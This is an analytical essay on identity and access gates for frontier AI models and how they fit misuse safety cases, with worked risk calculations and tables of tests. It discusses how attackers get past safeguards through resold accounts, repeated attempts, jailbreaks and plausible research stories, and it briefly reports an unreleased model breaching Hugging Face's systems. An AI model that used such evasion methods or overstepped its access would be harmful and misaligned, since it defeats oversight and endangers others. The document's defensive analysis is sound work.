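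American rules for handling dangerous pathogens already divide the work in a similar way. Institutions control access to their laboratories, but the federal government also assesses each person for security risks. The voluntary version of the proposal would lack that second check, although Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could vet users of the riskiest models. They accept that a state could set up a front institution, that a genuine researcher could misuse a tool slowly and carefully, and that the plan doesn't cover models people can download.

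### Proving one fact and nothing else

Digital credentials could let people prove they meet a condition without showing who they are. An issuer, usually a government, checks a person once and sends a digitally signed record to a wallet app on their phone. When a website asks whether the person is over 18, the app sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid record with an early enough birth date. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public signature key and receives only confirmation that the person is over 18. In the most private designs, which use zero-knowledge proofs, two websites can't tell that they have dealt with the same person.

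If users are completely anonymous, a website can't easily ban them, and one adult could lend the same credential to thousands of strangers. Cryptographers have partly solved this by having the app produce a code that stays the same each time a person uses one website but is different on every other website. The website can then limit each person to one account and block the code after misuse, without learning the person's name. Someone could still lend an unlocked phone to a child.

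In principle, a credential that proved citizenship would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans without storing anybody's passport. But most American users would have needed to have such a credential already, and few people anywhere do. Ofcom found that most British services did not yet use reusable credentials, partly because these weren't widely available when the law took effect. A dozen services did offer checks through a digital identity app, generally at no charge to the service.

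Credentials might bring back some of the people who refuse to upload documents. Cranor and colleagues think they could get more people to complete checks, but only if the credentials are reliable and reveal no more than necessary. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites a 2023 Jumio survey in which 68% of consumers worldwide, and 62% of Americans, were open to using a digital ID online. But Jumio sells identity checks, and willingness in a survey is a poor guide to what people do when a website asks for ID.

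Some people drop out even when a check is convenient. In one of the European pilots Goldman describes, participants who had already proved their age went on to a second site that accepted the earlier result, and only about 80% completed that step. Goldman also warns that tens of millions of Europeans will have no digital ID for the foreseeable future, and that central stores of identity data would attract criminals and make government surveillance easier. Zero-knowledge proofs partly address the surveillance concern, since the issuer need not learn where people use their credentials, but they don't help anyone who can't get a credential.

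AI companies also have no obvious institution to certify the facts they most want to know. Governments record birth dates and citizenship, but no register covers everyone who legitimately tests computer security. A professional body could issue credentials to its members, and a university to its biologists, which would combine this approach with Feldman and colleagues' proposal, but the credentials would be only as trustworthy as their issuers.

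The table sets out the main options, who would bear most of the cost, and how good the evidence on that cost is.

| Option | Main cost | Who bears most of it | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Unintended users get in | Anyone those users harm | 99% of adults finished it in a randomised experiment |
| Face estimate | Lost users and wrong estimates | The provider, and people whose faces the software misjudges | 51% finished it in the same experiment |
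| Identity document | Lost users and the risk of leaks | The provider, and people without documents | 23 to 27% finished it, or 18% with a live face check; fees range from pence to about $2 |
| Human review | Staff time and delay | Applicants, especially small organisations | Companies publish some target times but not staffing costs |
| Checks on sensitive requests | Interruptions and loss of privacy | Biologists and security professionals | A rough estimate of 0.85% of requests for pathogens; up to 5% of early Fable 5 sessions met its safeguards |
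| Vouching by institutions | Vetting work and exclusion of outsiders | Universities and independent researchers | A proposal without measured costs |
| Credentials that prove one fact | Issuing and maintaining them | Governments, and people who can't get one | Few services use them, and their completion rate for AI access is unknown |

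## How much weight can a gate bear in a safety case?

A gate strengthens a safety case mostly by making it harder for banned users to return. Suppose a developer's monitoring detects 5% of dangerous requests. Someone who needs 100 answers will almost certainly be detected, and a ban then stops them if they can't get another account. If another account costs ten cents, the ban hardly matters. A gate also reduces risk much less if one answer is enough to cause the harm, or if anyone can download a model that is nearly as capable.

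### From a threat to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help somebody cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

The developer first defines the threat by narrowing a broad danger, such as cyberattacks, to a specific route, such as writing a computer virus, and specifying the attacker. In this example, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The argument doesn't cover governments or rival laboratories, so the developer needs separate evidence that the assistant wouldn't add much to the danger they pose.

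As safeguards, the developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen both requests and answers. The developer also bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and a know-your-customer (KYC) check makes it hard for them to open new accounts. In this design, the gate only has to stop banned users from coming back, not establish that anyone is trustworthy.

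The developer then measures how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. It pays a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. The testers keep their accounts, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. The developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their recorded time. A second team finds out how much to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity check. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

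Finally, the developer uses the effort needed to evade the safeguards to estimate risk. Clymer and colleagues write the yearly risk as R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards reduce this added risk by making each attempt take longer. If someone needs r answers and could make Q requests a day of an unprotected assistant, the requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

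An example with invented numbers shows what the gate contributes. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. An unprotected assistant raises that chance to 10% for the 40% who would work for at least 60 days. The expected number of successes then rises from 0.10 to 0.46 a year.

Now suppose that someone must replace six banned accounts to get all the answers from a protected assistant. If each replacement takes ten days, the bans add 60 days and the project takes 120. Perhaps only 10% of people would persist that long, and expected successes then fall to 0.19. If each replacement takes ten minutes, the bans add one hour and expected successes stay at about 0.46. The refusals, classifiers and bans are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the gate.

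Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also counts only time, but someone who buys an account mostly spends money, so the developer has to decide how many days of effort a given price equals. They suggest testing the identity check only once for a given set of KYC measures, but continuing the other tests for as long as the AI model is deployed. The evidence on resale is a reason to repeat the identity test too. Resellers kept getting accounts after Anthropic tightened its checks, so an old measurement of the effort involved could soon be wrong.

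Access restrictions are also a fallback in this safety case. The developer promises to repair its safeguards within a month of learning that risk is heading above the limit, or to restrict access if it can't. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after somebody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question. A month would be soon enough in that case, but too late for an attack that takes a few days.

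### What the companies claim for their gates

Google DeepMind's plan gives access restrictions a supporting role. Shah and colleagues suggest vetting users in advance and restricting those who often trigger the monitors. They distinguish a safety case based on a model's inability to cause the harm from one based on tested safeguards, and a gate matters only to the second kind. They also acknowledge that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

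OpenAI lets access carry more of the argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For every plausible way a malicious user could do this, OpenAI must establish at least one of three claims before release:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model.
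- Usage monitoring: OpenAI will stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- Trust-based access: the people who get access won't use the model to cause the harm.

Because one claim can be enough, OpenAI could in principle cite its vetting alone to justify releasing a model with weak refusals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the policy doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. This gap is serious because one safeguard can stand in for the others.

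Trust-based access is also the hardest of these claims to test, because it is about what people will do later. The framework's example of a test is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. Suppose OpenAI admits 1,000 people and sees none. Even if monitoring would have caught every abuser, the result is compatible with an abuse rate of up to about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That could mean up to about 300 abusers among 100,000 similar people, or 600 if monitoring catches only half of abusers. Later users may also be less trustworthy than the first ones.

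OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* grades the company's access tiers for security work by trust, mission need and defensive impact. Need and impact are good reasons to give somebody access, but they don't make misuse less likely.

OpenAI suggests a more useful test in the framework, under usage monitoring. Red teams would try to create a certain number of accounts without detection, and OpenAI would measure their success against the resources they used. This is close to the account test that Clymer and colleagues propose, and it would produce a number that a safety case could use.

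OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still applied the framework in September when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

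OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes repeated attempts and compromised trusted identities in its threat model. It reports that Astra completed 2.4% of ordinary users' requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, and 92% of such requests from users with Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two approved tiers. An intruder in a Blue account therefore doesn't have to get past the refusals that block this kind of help. The gate matters much less for the most advanced attack requests, because Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them even with Blue access.

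These figures measure what an intruder gains by getting in, not how often intruders get in, but they help in judging how strong the gate has to be. OpenAI was cautious about opening the gate. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get the model for advanced security work before Daybreak Blue users.

Anthropic uses a gate in place of some safeguards. According to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. If Anthropic chooses a partner badly, those safeguards aren't there to limit the damage.

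It is hard to say how strong that gate should be, because Anthropic has set no formal limit on the risk it guards against and so has published no standard for it to meet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later risk report, points out that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous models, has no threshold for offensive cyber work and that the report does not rate it. The policy also did not require Anthropic to withhold the earlier Mythos Preview, according to *Section 1*, a summary of that model's system card.

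Anthropic does rate other dangers. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) treats sabotage by a model much as a safety case would, setting out a threat model and then numbered claims. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists mitigations for known chemical and biological weapons, including controls on who may be exempt from the classifiers. It quotes Anthropic's estimate of the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". That estimate covers all the mitigations together, so it doesn't show how much the access controls contribute.

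Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) provides some evidence from actual misuse. It describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This is encouraging, but those models were available for only part of the period, and Mythos had few users. Fable 5 was open to the public, so the result is due more to its blocks than to any gate. The report also can't include misuse that Anthropic missed, and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview came to light only because the intruders told a journalist.

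### One attempt or twenty

A low pass rate for one attempt can be misleading if people may keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting in at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A gate that stops 90% of attempts would therefore let in about 88% of people if each of them tried 20 times.

| Chance of passing on one attempt | After 5 attempts | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
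|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of entry below 5% over 20 attempts, a developer would need a pass rate of about 0.26%, nearly forty times lower than 10%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose 10 of 100 outsiders have a convincing forged passport and the check always rejects the other 90. The pass rate is 10%, but if everyone tries twenty times, the gate still admits only 10 people, not the 88 that the formula gives. Face scans fit the formula better because lighting and angle vary between attempts. This is one reason it was a mistake for Australian platforms to let children take the same check ten or more times. Someone who learns from each rejection will do better than the formula predicts.

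A developer should therefore measure success over many attempts instead of calculating it from a single attempt. OpenAI already does this for jailbreaks. In one of its tests, Astra counts as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks. The same rule would suit a gate. The developer could give each tester a fixed budget of time and money and count how many get an account.

Refusals also offer less protection against someone who keeps trying. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, and there are other safeguards besides refusals, but the calculation shows why a developer wants to ban people who keep trying. How well a ban works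 depends on how well the gate keeps those people from returning.

### Why the failure rates of several layers don't multiply

A gate gives developers a way to connect a person's requests over time, which refusals and classifiers do not. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and takes more context into account when monitoring those users. A user could escape these measures by opening a new account, unless an identity check shows OpenAI that the same person owns both.

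Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the correct combined rate only if failure at one layer makes failure at the next no more likely. Attackers differ too much in skill for that, since those who get past one layer tend to be the more skilled ones, who are also more likely to get past the next. So if the gate, the refusals and the classifiers each fail against 10% of attackers, the share who get past all three is higher than the one in a thousand that multiplication gives.

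Suppose 1,000 attackers face three layers of defense. Of these, 950 are amateurs who have a 5% chance of defeating each layer, and 50 are experts who have a 90% chance. Each layer's average failure rate is 9.25%, and multiplying the three rates gives an expected total of less than one successful attacker. In fact about 37 will get through, more than forty times as many, and nearly all of them will be experts, the people the developer should worry about most.

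The ability to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research may be enough to defeat every layer. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors have this ability. The same convincing research story could get them past the application reviewer, the model and the classifier. Anthropic counts states with weapons programmes among these actors, and such states can also supply a real laboratory and real scientists.

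Passing the gate can also switch off another layer, as it does by design for Mythos 5 and Daybreak Blue. Developers may also exempt people who never went through a customer programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that contractors' conversations ran for eleven months without its biological classifiers. A safety case that multiplied the layers' failure rates for ordinary customers would not have applied to those contractors.

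Developers can make their layers of safeguards less alike. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the same weakness is less likely to appear in both. This should help against a strangely worded prompt that exploits a quirk of training, but less against a plausible lie, which could deceive well-designed safeguards of any kind.

Clymer and colleagues avoid the multiplication by adding up the time each obstacle takes to overcome. But they time account replacement and jailbreaking with different teams, and a single attacker may be unusually good at both. A developer could check for this by having some testers attack the whole system, starting at the sign-up page and continuing after each ban.

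### When a ban holds

Ryan Greenblatt makes the best case for gates in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. He wanted a defence against bioterrorism that would work even if users could often trick a model. He proposes removing dangerous biology from the main model and offering it through a separate service, which might cost five times as much. Users would have to submit something like a passport. Several AI monitors would check for suspicious requests, and human experts would examine the worst. Anyone they found attempting bioterrorism would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI.

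The monitors in this scheme don't have to be very good. Greenblatt supposes that a terrorist needs answers to 100 requests and that the monitors have a 5% chance of detecting each one. The chance of detecting at least one is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The same formula applies to repeated attempts to pass the gate, where an intruder has to succeed only once, but here repetition works against the intruder, who must avoid detection all 100 times.

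This burdens honest users. Greenblatt assumes that the monitors send 0.1% of harmless requests to human reviewers. At that rate, a biologist who made 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one review, though a competent reviewer should clear the biologist.

The calculation also assumes that the first detection ends the attempt. If attackers can replace banned accounts, they can continue by paying for new ones. The table shows the average cost of replacement accounts for an attacker who needs 100 answers, assuming that every detected request goes unanswered and leads to an immediate ban.

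| Requests the monitors detect | Average number of replacement accounts | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | $0.53 | $26 | $5,300 |
| 20% | 25 | $2.50 | $125 | $25,000 |
| 50% | 100 | $10 | $500 | $100,000 |

In the Cambridge index, average prices for accounts verified by text message range from about ten cents to five dollars. At those prices, even excellent monitoring would cost an attacker no more than $500. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 per account, monitors that detect half of all requests would cost the attacker three times the $30,000 budget of a novice in Clymer and colleagues' model. If monitors detected only 5% of requests, each account would have to cost nearly $6,000 to exhaust that budget. Monitoring and the gate therefore make each other more valuable, and neither achieves much if the other is very weak.

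Getting past a passport check should cost much more than getting past a text-message check, but a safety case most needs a figure for how much more. Anthropic's first report on distillation describes 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows that organised buyers can replace accounts in bulk. A lone terrorist could buy from the same resellers, though the resellers might drop a customer whose requests kept getting their accounts closed.

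An identity check also exposes people to arrest, which the table leaves out. A terrorist who has submitted a genuine passport risks prison after one detected request, and buying a cheap replacement account does not remove that risk. Somebody using a stolen identity or a reseller is much harder to find. The check therefore works best against people who cannot or will not obtain a false identity, which may well include many of the novices in the safety case.

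Greenblatt considers the risk from many attackers. If 200 people try independently, each with a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. He proposes treating early cases as a warning. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts that used the service, the company would have to shut it down or make its monitoring much more reliable. This is sensible, but it relies on the first attackers being among those who get caught.

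The problem is harder if the attacker needs only a few answers. If monitors have a 5% chance of detecting each answer, they would catch an attacker who needs ten answers only 40% of the time, and one who needs a single answer only 5% of the time. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with biological weapons, but acknowledges that this may be a crux. A commenter on his post argues that a model with superhuman abilities could do serious damage with a handful of answers, and would also attract governments. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

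Cybersecurity has moved in that direction since Greenblatt wrote. He expected AI mainly to make hackers' labour cheaper, so that a company might tolerate up to 100,000 criminal requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was given a goal and standard tools and developed a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervising it were not allowed to contribute ideas. When a model can do this, the number of requests is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

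A model that works for 12 hours takes many separate steps, so monitoring still offers many chances to intervene. But the intervention has to stop the work while it is under way, because banning the user the next morning would be too late, even if the gate then reliably kept them out.

### What if anyone can download a similar model?

People a gate turns away may be able to use an open-weight model instead. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has measured how often different models refuse to help. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 542 prompts written by experts. Models should refuse 249 of these for everybody, answer 144 harmless ones, and answer the other 149 only for verified researchers, so more than a third of the 398 dangerous prompts require an access gate.

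SecureBio tested 52 models. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10%. No open-weight model refused even half. SecureBio also estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

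Many models, including new ones, refuse weakly. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the test, reports that most of the 52 models gave a substantive response to at least some of the dangerous prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares 13 models, and the new model Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, at 64.6%.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much help a model gives. An open-weight model may answer a dangerous question wrongly, or too vaguely to be useful, and SecureBio hasn't yet scored the quality of the answers. It also hasn't tested resistance to jailbreaks, so the best closed models may be less secure than their refusal rates suggest. Refusal rates can also change quickly, so a developer that cites one in a safety case has to keep measuring it. While SecureBio was finishing the study, refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, and those by GPT-5.5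 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell.

*Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike into attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026. The attacker took data on roughly 68,000 people from seven financial firms, relying mainly on ARTEX, a free, open-source hacking tool. This may look like proof that gates are useless. CrowdStrike traced the attacker through files he had left open on the internet, and Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better.

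The case is weaker evidence against gates than it seems. ARTEX is a hacking tool, not an open-weight model, and the attacker also used commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. He evidently found paid products worth using even though free tools were available. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that he may live in Guangdong province. If he does, he was using Claude from China, where Anthropic refuses commercial access, so a gate failed. Investigators found him without an identity check only because he was careless, and by then he had the data.

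Clymer and colleagues' model can quantify the open-weight objection. In the earlier example, the gate reduced the expected number of successful attacks from 0.46 to 0.19 a year, preventing 0.27. Suppose 60 days of work with an open-weight model gives anyone a 5% chance of success, compared with 10% for the closed model. If people who give up on the closed model switch to the open one, the gate prevents only 0.15 successful attacks a year. If the open-weight model is as good as the closed one, the gate prevents none.

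A gate is therefore worth about as much as the advantage of the model behind it, and only while that advantage lasts. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the gate delays unintended users' access to that level of capability by at most four months. That delay can be very useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch flaws in the meantime. Each new model also brings a new advantage to protect.

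A four-month delay is less useful in biology, because people can't be patched the way software can. If a novice needs a certain level of help to make a weapon, a gate on a closed model can prevent an attack only until an open-weight model offers that help. After that, the gate can only deny attackers whatever extra help the closed model would give them, which may still be considerable if the open-weight model often makes mistakes.

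Developers can also use the objection as an excuse. If other models already make an attack easy, a developer can show that its model adds little risk even without a gate, and every other developer can say the same. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

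### What each kind of gate can support

No gate by itself can support the claim that a model is safe. Each can support narrower claims, which a developer can combine with evidence about refusals and monitoring. The table lists the main claims and the tests that would justify them. In every test that uses intruders, the developer should let them try repeatedly and give them at least as much time and money as the attackers in its threat model.

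| Gate | Claim it can support | Test the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Users have seen the rules and accepted them | Check that the page states the rules clearly and that the provider keeps a record |
| Tick-box | Some honest outsiders turn back | Randomly show visitors a page with or without the box, and learn from another source who is an outsider |
| Document check | Few outsiders get in under a false identity | Have testers apply with borrowed and forged documents, as far as the law allows, and count how many ever succeed |
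| Document check | Banned users seldom return | Ban testers, pay them to come back, and record the time and money they spend; repeat as methods and market prices change |
| Document check | One person can't hold many accounts | Have testers open as many accounts as they can, and follow the price of verified accounts on the black market |
| Organisational vetting | Invented or unsuitable organisations rarely get approval | Submit realistic false applications without warning the reviewers |
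| Organisational vetting | Only approved staff use the access | Audit the customer's user list, and test whether a shared account or leaked key triggers an alarm |
| Organisational vetting | Approved users seldom misuse the model | Widen access slowly, and have some approved users stage misuse to measure how much of it monitoring detects |
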